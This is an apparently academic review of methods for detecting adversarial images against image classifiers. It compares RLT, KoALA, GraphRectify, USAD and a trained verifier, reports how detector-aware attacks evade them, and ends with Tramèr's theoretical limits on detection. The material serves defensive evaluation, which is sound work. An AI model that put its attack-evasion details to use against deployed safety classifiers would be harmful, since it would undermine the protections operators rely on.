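RLT also works with other kinds of classifier, though not always as well. On a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 95.1% for FGSM, 90.7% for PGD and 99.99% for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-100, its AUC for FGSM was 88.2%, below LID's 91.1%.

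Fitting RLT takes only clean images, but someone still has to choose the layers at which RT and LT start. Choosing the best starting layer for each gave an average AUC 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than using the same layer for both, and up to 3.6 points higher for a single attack. Comparing AUCs to find these layers requires adversarial images, so an operator without any might get slightly worse results.

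### KoALA and labels that disagree

RLT leaves the classifier unchanged and adds networks beside it. Li and Shoukry's *KoALA* (2025) instead replaces the classifier's last layer with two simple rules for choosing a label and flags the image if the two labels differ.

Both rules start from the image's embedding, the list of activations just before the final layer, rescaled so that its values are positive and add up to 1. Each class has a prototype, such as the average embedding of its training images. One rule picks the prototype $c$ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the embedding $p$, which VisionGuard also uses to compare class probabilities. The other counts the coordinates in which $c$ and $p$ are far apart and picks the prototype with the lowest count:

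$$L_0(c,p) = \#\{\,i : |c_i - p_i| > \tau\mu\,\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference over all coordinates, and the experiments set $\tau$ to 0.75. An invented example with four coordinates shows how the rules can disagree about the embedding (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25):

| Prototype | Differences | Divergence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat: 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02 | 4 |
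| Dog: 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

The embedding differs slightly from the cat prototype in every coordinate and greatly from the dog prototype in one. The divergence favours "cat" and the count favours "dog", so KoALA flags the image. Li and Shoukry reason that an attacker with a limited budget can spread the change over many coordinates or concentrate it in a few, but will struggle to mislead both rules in the same direction.

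The "$L_0$" in KoALA's full name refers to a count of embedding coordinates, not to few-pixel attacks. Changing one pixel can alter all of these coordinates. The experiments used only dense perturbations, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

In an ordinary network, the two rules often disagree about clean images too. KoALA flagged so many clean images with an unmodified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that clean accuracy was 5.26%. Li and Shoukry therefore fine-tune the network on clean images until each embedding is close to the right prototype and far from the others by both measures. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to 74.48% for ResNet-18, and from 2.40% to 70.88% for CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet.

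The original ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 95.16%, so a drop to 74.48% would be a lot to give up for a detector. But the paper reports 85.04% and 94.78% in other tables for the same network and training objective. Depending on which of the three figures is right, KoALA lowers clean accuracy by between 0.38 and 20.68 percentage points. At the lowest figure, the system would fail on about one clean image in four.

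The detection results also depend on how success is defined. The paper reports a recall of 0.81 for PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but it counts an attacked image as a success if KoALA either flags it or labels it correctly. Another table gives a detection rate of 64.28% for the same attack and network, measured only on images that KoALA had accepted as clean before the attack. The abstract's higher figures for CIFAR-10, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, are for KoALA+, which adds coordinates to move the prototypes further apart. The detection rate of KoALA+ for PGD was 71.26%.

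Li and Shoukry also tested feature squeezing, which detected 100% of PGD images but only 14% of Carlini-Wagner images, nearly the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. KoALA reports no FPR at a common threshold for either its own detection rates or the comparison, so the ranking is weak evidence of which detector is better.

In a side experiment on CLIP, adding cosine similarity as a third rule raised recall at 2/255 from 0.85 to 0.94. The researchers think this happened because the attack left the embedding in a region where all three rules gave nearly random answers. Three random answers rarely agree, so the system flagged the image. The detector caught more attacks only because this version of the classifier was easier to break.

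### Moving a detector to a new classifier

The 40th activation in one classifier represents something different from the 40th activation in another, so a detector trained on one classifier's activations may become useless if an operator replaces that classifier. In *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to keep most of the old detector instead of training a new one.

Their detector first works with the original classifier:

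1. Reduce the activations at four inner stages to one list of 128 numbers per stage, using a small trainable layer for each.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, treating negative values as zero. Then update each list by mixing in the lists most similar to it, and repeat the mixing once.
3. Pass a summary of the mixed lists and their similarities to a small network, which gives the probability of an attack.

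The detector learns from clean images and images attacked with PGD at 8/255. Like RT, it looks for unusual relations between layers, but it learns these relations from examples of attacks.

When a new classifier arrives, the mixing step and the final network stay frozen. The defender trains only new layers for step 1 and a correction for each list:

$$\tilde v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\big).$$

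$R_i$ is a small network, and $v_i^{\text{old}}$ is the corresponding list from the old classifier for the same image. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the correction changes each number by at most 0.1. The old classifier must also process every image, which adds computation even though nobody uses its predictions any more.

The tests covered CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with three changes of network and between 1% and 100% of the new training data. Every attack targeted the classifier and the detector together. The average AUC was 87.7% for GraphRectify, 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier, and 29.9% for the old detector without adaptation.

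Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the 29.9% to a mismatch between the two networks' activations. The figure is probably so far below 50% because the attack is designed to lower the detector's score, so a detector with little robustness will rate attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't help, because the attacker could then raise the score instead.

Transfer helped most when the new network was of a different type. When the detector was transferred from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones and similar devices, GraphRectify's average AUC was 85.0%, compared with 78.1% for training from scratch. But with only 1% of the data, training from scratch was better on average (78.9% against 76.4%), and on STL-10 it stayed ahead until the share reached 25%. This is a drawback because a shortage of data is one of the main reasons to reuse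 a detector.

The reference to the old classifier also seems necessary. Replacing the old classifier's lists with zeros reduced the average AUC to 81.9%, below that of a detector trained from scratch, so freezing the old detector's later stages is not enough to make the transfer worthwhile. The paper doesn't report TPR at a low FPR, and GraphRectify's accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was only 70.8%.

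### USAD's verdicts on batches

RLT, KoALA and GraphRectify test each image separately. USAD, the batch test from Zhou and colleagues, compares in two ways the batch's activations in the layer just before the output with those of the clean reference set.

One comparison is of feature spread. For a set of images with features $f(x)$ and a similarity measure $\ell$, the spread is

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),f(x))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),f(x'))],$$

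where $x$ and $x'$ are two images from the same set. With the Gaussian similarity that Zhou and colleagues use, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. If that average is 0.8 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4. Adversarial images can be either more or less spread out than clean ones, so the test has to consider differences in both directions.

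The other comparison concerns the response to noise. USAD adds Gaussian noise to the images and measures how their features vary together. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of adversarial images to be less stable because these images often lie close to a decision boundary. PASA's experiments found the opposite for strong attacks on CIFAR-10, where noise disturbed the clean images more. However, the two methods measure different things, and USAD tests for a difference from the clean images rather than relying on instability alone.

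USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for the correlation between them, and gets its threshold from a permutation test:

1. Put the reference images and the batch into one pool.
2. Divide the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes and calculate the statistic again.
3. Repeat this many times and flag the batch if its real statistic is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the real division is just another random division, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. This threshold can be set without adversarial examples. But the test detects any difference in spread or noise response, and a change of camera or lighting might also produce one.

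Earlier tests of this kind compared the average position of the features. Zhou and colleagues found that such a test had a power of 91.4% with 100 adversarial images per batch but 59.3% with 20. The features of attacked images were clearly more spread out than those of clean images, but the two groups' averages often overlapped. USAD measures the spread directly. With ten images per batch, it reached a power of essentially 100% against dense perturbations of 4/255, at least 24.8% better than the earlier tests.

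That result is for batches with no clean images. One adversarial image in a batch of 50 has much less influence. If the clean images have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other and the adversarial image has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, the spread rises from 0.200 to 0.224, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two clean batches. A batch that passes the test may therefore still contain an adversarial image.

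When USAD flags a batch, the operator still doesn't know which images are adversarial or how many there are. If ten of the 50 images are adversarial, refusing the whole batch would turn away 40 honest users. The operator could split the batch and test each half, but the test gets weaker as batches shrink, and every additional test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Splitting also can't continue down to one image, because measuring feature spread requires comparing images. A single image does have a response to noise, but USAD's threshold for that response applies to batches, so an operator who wanted verdicts on individual images would need a new threshold and a new test of how well it works.

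## Tests against attackers who know the detector

Nearly every detection rate so far was measured against attackers who ignored the detector. RLT, which looks for disagreement between a classifier's layers, flagged 99.27% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate. When the attacker also targets RLT, the system withstands the attack on only about a fifth to a third of images.

An attacker who knows the detector needs an image that gets the wrong label and scores below the detector's threshold. Suppose an attacker can raise three pixels by up to 8 levels each, and the label changes once the increases add up to 12. The detector flags an image if any two of the increases differ by more than 5. A fixed attack might choose increases of 8, 4 and 0, which the detector flags. Increases of 4, 4 and 4 also add up to 12, but the detector doesn't flag them. A real image has thousands of values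 to adjust, so there are usually many ways to change the label, and a fixed attack finds only the ones its procedure leads to.

A detector is secure only if no allowed change satisfies both conditions. An insecure detector may still help by leaving the attacker fewer options or forcing a larger perturbation.

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported that they had bypassed ten detection methods. Orthogonal-PGD, an attack from 2021, tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector without needing a weight to balance the two goals. Later papers, including the one on RLT, used it to test new detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify against detector-aware attacks because detectors that look reliable against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who know about them.

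A more recent test of older detectors had much the same result as the 2017 one. In *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) attacked LID, the Mahalanobis detector, a detector built from an image-generating network, and a new detector. The new detector trains small networks to imitate a larger one on clean images, and treats an image as suspicious if they imitate it poorly. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 (about 26/255) and counted as successful if it fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at a 10% FPR.

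On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack evaded every detector at a very high rate. On SVHN house numbers, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the new detector and almost always against the others. On MNIST, it failed against all four detectors. The Mahalanobis detector had clearly been the best against fixed PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the ranking from fixed attacks did not predict how well detectors would withstand this attack.

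Even the 20% is a lower bound, because the attack took 20 steps and had no restarts. Rojas argues that a longer search would be impractical because trying all the settings on one image already takes about 100 seconds on a graphics card. That is an obstacle for a thesis that tests many images, but an attacker who needs only one image can easily wait longer.

### RLT's results on CIFAR-10

Yun and colleagues ran Orthogonal-PGD against RLT and several other detectors. The table shows the robust accuracy of the whole system at two budgets, 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and 8/255:

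| Detector | 0.01, 5% FPR | 0.01, 50% FPR | 8/255, 5% FPR | 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.40% | 99.58% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 83.70% | 0.00% | 28.20% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM) | 1.20% | 46.00% | 0.00% | 38.00% |

DLA trains a network on the activations of a classifier's dense layers. SPAM is the smaller of the two steganalysis feature sets. At a 5% FPR, BEYOND is better than RLT at the small budget and worse at the large one, so a test at a single budget could have favored either detector.

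These percentages count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. A score of 33.70% means that the attack got past both the classifier and the detector on 663 of every 1,000 such images. The undefended classifier labels 92.49% of clean images correctly, so 33.70% of those images is about 31% of the whole test set. Tramèr's measure, which also penalises false alarms, would give an even lower figure.

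RLT is more robust than either of its two parts alone, the test of the inner layers (RT) or the test of the final answer (LT). When the defender used only one part and the attacker targeted it, robust accuracy at 8/255 and a 5% FPR was about 17%, half of what the combination achieved.

A second attack included RLT's complete score in the attacker's objective, in the form given in the first section. Yun and colleagues tried three weights for the detector's part of the objective, and RLT kept 20.72–23.39% robust accuracy at a 5% FPR. The attack was strongest at the largest weight, so a larger one might lower robust accuracy further. At a 25% FPR, RLT kept 44.48–54.32%, compared with 19.45% for BEYOND.

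Yun and colleagues also measured whether the attacker's two goals conflict. On 1,000 images that ordinary PGD had already altered, they compared the direction that most strengthens the wrong answer with the direction that most lowers the RT part of the score. The median cosine similarity was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite, and the similarity was negative on 99.8% of the images. An attacker who starts from such an image and tries to lower the RT part of the score will therefore tend to undo the misclassification. On clean images, however, the median was −0.03, so the two directions were almost unrelated. An attacker who pursues both goals from the start may never reach images where the goals conflict so strongly, which would explain why RLT still fails on most images despite this conflict.

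### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

When Yun and colleagues replace the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, they report robust accuracy of 93.32–93.57% for the same attack, budget and FPR. That is about 70 points higher with the same detector method, which raises the question of how much of the 93% comes from the classifier alone.

The results don't include this classifier's robust accuracy without RLT. If the classifier alone withstood the attack on 65% of the images, RLT would have to catch about 28 of the remaining 35 in every hundred, which would be impressive against an informed attacker. If the classifier alone withstood it on 85%, RLT would have to catch only about 8 of the remaining 15.

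At a 25% FPR, BEYOND's robust accuracy rises from 19.45% with the ordinary classifier to 93.20% with a trained one. With the trained classifier, RLT reaches 93.97–95.40%. The gap between the two detectors shrinks from at least 25 points to about one or two, so the trained classifier seems to account for much of the robust accuracy. If every row used the same classifier, that classifier can't account for all of the accuracy, because a third defence in the table reaches only 75.09%, and the classifier without any detector should not do better than that.

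Yun and colleagues do give before-and-after figures for three trained classifiers in a separate experiment. The last column here follows from the first two:

| Classifier alone | Classifier with RLT | Share of mislabelled attacked images that RLT flags |
|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 77.44% | 76% |
| 12.71% | 74.57% | 71% |
| 55.88% | 83.08% | 62% |

RLT adds 27 points to the most robust of the three classifiers. It also flags a smaller share of that classifier's mistakes, perhaps because attacks that still fool a robust classifier change the image's content more convincingly.

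These figures don't settle the question about the 93%, because they count all attacked images, including those the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. If a trained classifier got 15% of clean images wrong, those images would lower the 83.08% unless RLT flagged them, but the 93% would exclude them. The table also gives no FPR. With the ordinary classifier, RLT reaches 69–75% robust accuracy under the weighted attack only at a 50% FPR, so the 77% for a classifier that is barely robust by itself may come from a similarly high FPR.

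Excluding images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack also makes a trained classifier look better than it is. If it labelled 80% of clean images correctly, 93.3% of those would be about 75% of the test set. The combination may well be the strongest defence in these experiments, but it still requires retraining the classifier.

### Signature-guided training

Another way to combine the two methods is to leave the classifier alone and adversarially train the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, copy the classifier $f$ to make a second network $g$, the verifier. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an attacked version $\tilde{x}$, training minimises

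$$\mathcal{L}(g(x),y) + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}(g(\tilde{x}),y) + 0.5\,D(f(x),g(x)),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' class probabilities. The first two terms teach the verifier the right label for the clean and attacked versions, and the third keeps its answers on clean images close to the classifier's.

The suspicion score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 15%, the score is 0.85. Each class has its own threshold, set on clean images, and the measured false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

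The "signatures" in the method's name affect only the choice of training attacks. For each class, the researchers select up to 256 classifier activations that best separate real images of that class from adversarial images aimed at it. They then train the verifier on attacks that both fool the classifier and imitate the usual values of these activations.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, about 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The rate was almost the same for three attack methods, although the verifier was not trained on two of them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a sign that the verifier has learned something that such attacks share. But the similar rates are less surprising than they may seem, because all three methods use gradients under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit and one finishes with the kind of PGD used in training.

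The hardest test for the verifier was a detector-aware version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 3.0. On CIFAR-10, 95.63% of successful attacks passed the verifier. At a 5% false positive rate, the verifier flagged 2.73% of the attacked images, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than an attacked one.

The size of the perturbation may be part of the reason. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger perturbations than those used to train the verifier. STL-10 images normally measure 96 × 96 pixels, so the same change to every value has a length of about 5.2. The limit of 3.0 is therefore stricter on STL-10, where only 37.60% of successful attacks passed.

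The four simpler detectors in the comparison did far worse, even at 8/255. They were a version of the Mahalanobis detector, a logistic regression on activations, and two scores based on the classifier's outputs. When the attacker targeted each one directly, 98–100% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 went undetected. The AUC was at most about 3% for all four, so attacked images usually scored as cleaner than real clean ones.

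The verifier's advantage comes from adversarially training a second network, not from the signatures. Without the signatures, the share of PGD attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.23% to 51.07%, and the AUC rose from 79.10% to 83.24%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Removing the detector-aware training raised the share of attacks that passed from 53.80% to 99.80% in one comparison.

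This raises the question of whether the verifier could replace the classifier. The verifier labelled 85.70% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.43% for the classifier, so keeping both preserves the better labels for images that pass. The most important test for this design is whether the pair resists attacks better than the verifier alone, because that would show what detection adds to adversarial training. The published results compare the pair only with other detectors and with variants of itself.

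### Feature spread and noise response in USAD

To evade a batch test, an informed attacker has to make the images look normal as a group. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD so that it also reduced the difference between the batch and the clean reference images. They attacked each of USAD's two measurements separately and then the combined test, with a budget of 4/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Every image in the batch was adversarial.

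| Test | Fixed attack, 10 images | Detector-aware, 10 images | Detector-aware, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| Combined (USAD) | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

Feature spread detected the fixed attack perfectly but was close to useless against the informed one, with power near the 0.05 expected from flagging batches at random. The response to noise was much weaker against the fixed attack but lost little against the informed one, so a comparison on fixed attacks alone would have favored the wrong measurement. Zhou and colleagues think that an attacker can adjust how widely the features spread but can't easily make an image stable under noise while keeping it misclassified.

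USAD caught 81.8% of batches, which is surprisingly high. If two independent tests caught 18.6% and 38.8% of batches, at least one of them would catch about 50%. An attacker may struggle to suppress both signals at once, or the combined score may be harder to optimise, making the attack on it weaker. Running the attack on feature spread against the combined test would help to distinguish these explanations, since a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

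With 20 images, the power of the combined test recovers to 0.998, which Zhou and colleagues consider a key advantage over detectors that judge one image at a time. The attacker can remove this advantage by sending fewer adversarial images. Clean images in the batch already weaken USAD against fixed attacks, and an informed attacker could both mix in clean images and target the test.

### What a credible test needs

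A detector can look strong because the attack on it was weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore ask testers to attack each detector directly, include attacks that weren't used in its training, and check that every image stays within the perturbation limit. They also ask testers to report how often the attack fools the classifier, because a low number of evasions could be due to a good detector or a failed attack. In their own tests, the attacks fooled the classifier between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the time.

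Most of these attacks follow gradients, which RLT unintentionally makes uninformative. It converts each score to a rank among stored clean scores, and the rank changes in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so it can't guide the attack even if the detector is easy to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem by computing gradients from a smooth approximation of the ranking, while still judging the attack by the real score.

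An attack that needs no gradients can reveal gradient masking that the testers missed. Yun and colleagues ran one called SimBA, which reduced the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.54% with 1,000 queries per image. With RLT at a 5% FPR, robust accuracy was 97.62%. But SimBA used only the classifier's outputs, not RLT's score, so this was another fixed attack. The test helps check for gradient masking in the classifier but not in the detector. A gradient-free attack that also used the detector's score would be a much better test.

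The result also depends on the attack's objective. For RLT at 8/255, Yun and colleagues measured 33.70% under Orthogonal-PGD and 20.72% under the weighted attack. The lower figure is the better estimate of security, though it is still an upper bound.

Restarts matter because an attacker can try again from a different random starting point and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on an image had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed is 83%. Testers should therefore count the attack on an image as successful if any attempt succeeds. Yun and colleagues instead average over five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 8 points for their strongest setting. They list restarts and stronger detector-aware attacks among the remaining work.

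Finally, the result has to hold at an FPR that an operator could accept. RLT's robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD is 80.77%, but at that setting the detector flags half of all clean images.

### Attackers who know less

Defenders reply that few attackers know this much. Rojas accepts that partial knowledge may be more realistic than complete knowledge. For example, an operator might train many detectors from different random seeds, and the attacker wouldn't know which one is in use. Yun and colleagues also report results for fixed attacks separately.

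If an operator mainly faces people who run standard attack software against a well-known classifier, a detector that catches 99% of their PGD images at a 5% false positive rate is useful, even if a specialist could evade it. Results on fixed attacks support limited claims like this one, provided that the paper names the attacks and doesn't call the detector secure or robust in general.

The reply is much weaker for a detector whose design is public. Yun and colleagues have released RLT's code, and fitting RLT takes only clean images, so an attacker who has the classifier could build a similar detector and test attacks on it. How well those attacks would work against the original is uncertain, since the two detectors would differ in their training data and random seeds.

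One experiment suggests that an attacker who knows only half of the detector can be nearly as effective as one who knows all of it. At 8/255 and a 50% FPR, RLT kept 68.53% robust accuracy when the attacker targeted the complete score. It kept 72.06% when the attacker targeted only RT and 73.05% when the attacker targeted only LT, less than five points more in each case. The attacker still had exact access to the half it targeted, and the gap could be larger at a 5% FPR, but an operator shouldn't assume that hiding part of the design will restore the detection rates measured on fixed attacks.

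## Mathematical limits and guarantees

A proof can cover every change up to a given size, including attacks that no experiment has tried. The best-known proof about detectors, by Tramèr, shows that if computing time is ignored, detecting adversarial examples within a given distance is as hard as classifying them correctly within half that distance.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector, taken together with its classifier, is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$: it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that always gives a label:

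1. Run the detector on the incoming image $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

This classifier correctly classifies every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. A label from step 1 is correct because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The search in step 2 always succeeds because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other image first, but that image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label is also correct.

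The argument works for each image separately, so the classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least the detector's robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$. Clean accuracy can't fall, because step 1 keeps every label the detector gives a clean image.

For example, suppose each image is a single pixel that can take any numerical value, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The detector answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it, but a search from 0 to 8 finds only "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both labels, so the answer could be wrong.

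Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. Two errors can't turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. It can correct only one by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search makes the classifier unusable in practice. With a budget of 4 levels in either direction, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine options, which gives up to $9^{3072}$ candidates. A gradient search would be much faster, but it could miss the accepted image, so the proof would no longer hold.

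### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector labels $\hat{x}$ with the classifier, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat{x}$.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels every image within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean image $x$. The detector then accepts $x$. If it also accepts an attacked image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the classifier must give every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ the same label as $\hat{x}$. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so its label is correct and is the same as the label of $\hat{x}$. The classifier therefore labels $\hat{x}$ correctly.

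This detector lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because it accepts and correctly labels a clean image only where the classifier is robust. In the one-pixel example, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5 would correctly label a clean cat at 2, but a detector with a search radius of 4 would reject it.

The two theorems limit how much the option to reject can add to robust accuracy. In Tramèr's figures for CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifier kept about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 was presumably in between. The reverse construction would turn the 79% at 4/255 into 79% with detection at 8/255, a gain of at most 20 points. But it would need another impossible search and would reject or mislabel about a fifth of clean images.

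### Why the theorem tests plausibility

None of this proves that a fast, robust detector can't exist. Such a detector would imply that a robust classifier exists, though one that takes far too long to run. That is consistent with what researchers already assume, which is that robust classification is possible because people do it.

Tramèr's case for scepticism therefore depends on why robust classification is difficult. The construction uses an already trained detector, so the resulting classifier needs no extra training data. Data seems to be the main limit on robustness, since adversarially trained networks can correctly classify all the attacked images in CIFAR-10's training set but do much worse on new ones. A proof for an artificial task also shows that robustness requires more data, however much computation is available. If the same is true of photographs, a detector that implies a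 record-breaking classifier is as surprising as the classifier itself.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that unlimited computation at classification time would not add much robustness. Nobody knows whether that is true, and someone who expects a large gain has less reason to distrust the detector.

Some limits on classifiers carry over exactly to detectors. If no classifier can get its error below a given level at distance $\epsilon$, no detector can do so at $2\epsilon$. (The paper has $\epsilon/2$ here, but its theorem gives $2\epsilon$.) Limits that come only from computing time don't carry over, because the constructed classifier has no bound on how long it can run.

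### Fourteen published detectors

To compare detectors with classifiers, Tramèr converts published error rates into a lower limit on robust accuracy with detection:

$$1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{share of attacked images missed} + \text{clean error}).$$

Adding the three errors may count some images twice, so the detector's implied claim could be even stronger.

One detector for CIFAR-10, published by Miller and colleagues in 2019, reported results that convert to at least 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 30% at that distance. Several detectors from earlier sections fail the same check:

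| Detector | Dataset | Claimed distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked principal components | ImageNet | 10/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 76% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 81% | 59% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 ($\ell_2$) | 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 ($\ell_2$) | 67% | 54% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a better classifier than any known at the time. Some margins were small, such as 7% against 5% and 43% against 36%, so not all 12 amount to a breakthrough. The sample excludes papers that report only an AUC, which can't be converted in this way.

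Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, but the survey treats their results as claims about every attack. The comparison doesn't refute a paper that claims only to detect FGSM and PGD.

A detector's claimed robustness can be implausible even if it was tested against a detector-aware attack. Under such an attack on CIFAR-10, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had an FPR of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error of 5%. Subtracting these from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4.0, while the best classifier had 10% at 2.0. On MNIST, the same paper used a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector should flag.

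### Checking RLT

The check can be applied to a recent method, RLT, which detects attacks by looking for disagreement between layers. At 5% FPR and 8/255, Yun and colleagues' system accepts and correctly labels 88.70% of clean images, and only 0.73% of fixed PGD attacks succeed. If no attack did better, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 88%, which implies a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr's benchmark at that radius is 79%. This gap is a reason to doubt that stronger attacks would fail, and detector-aware attacks do cut RLT's robust accuracy to about 21%.

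The 93.32% for RLT with an adversarially trained classifier is harder to judge because its value as a share of all images depends on that classifier's clean accuracy. False alarms must also be subtracted, although some may occur on images already counted as failures.

With a clean accuracy of 85%, the system's robust accuracy with detection would be between 74% and 79%, and with 90%, it would be between 79% and 84%. The result therefore can't exceed the 79% benchmark if clean accuracy is below about 84.7%, and must exceed it if clean accuracy is above about 90%. Because adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, the 93% doesn't necessarily mean the system set a record. The benchmark also dates from 2021, and any better classifier since then would make the result less surprising. Passing the check wouldn't show that the 93% would hold under a stronger attack.

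### Counting changed pixels

Tramèr's paper doesn't apply the theorem to few-pixel attacks, but the proof extends to them directly. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the number of changed pixels is such a distance. For example, if one step changes two pixels and the next changes three, the result differs from the original in at most five pixels.

Suppose a detector is robust to any five changed pixels. If an attacker changes two, the constructed classifier searches every image that differs from the attacked one in at most two pixels. These images include the clean one and differ from it in at most four pixels, so every label the detector accepts is correct. The classifier is therefore robust to two changed pixels. Making it robust to three would require a detector robust to six.

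A detector that caught every one-pixel attack would not imply any advance in robust classification. Converting a detector into a classifier halves the number of changed pixels it can handle, rounded down, so a one-pixel detector guarantees only a classifier with clean accuracy. Similarly, a parity bit reveals that one bit of a message has flipped, but not which one.

Exhaustive search is infeasible even for two pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has about 524,000 pairs of pixels, and each pair can take $(256^3)^2$ colour combinations, giving about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ candidates. At half a millisecond each, checking them all would take more than two billion years.

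For an odd number of changed pixels, the reverse construction guarantees robustness to one fewer. The proof relies on an image halfway between two others, and no such image exists when the two differ in five pixels, because any image between them differs from one or the other in at least three. A classifier that is robust to two changed pixels therefore gives a detector that is robust to only four.

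Checking a claim about a few-pixel detector also requires a good benchmark for robust classification when the same number of pixels is changed. In the one-pixel experiments, the attack failed on 65–77% of correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10, even though the networks were undefended. A high detection rate may therefore be less surprising for attacks that change very few pixels than for dense perturbations.

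The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, in which all the changed pixels must be next to each other, because patch size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. One patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right produce an image that no single patch of their combined size could produce.

### Certified detection

For some images, a certified classifier comes with a proof that no change within a given distance will alter the label. The unit from the section on activations is a simple example. It has 3,072 weights of 0.05 or −0.05, so changing every pixel value by up to 4/255 can move its output by at most about 2.4. Suppose a positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An image with an output of 3 then has a certificate at 4/255, because its output would stay positive, at about 0.6 or more.

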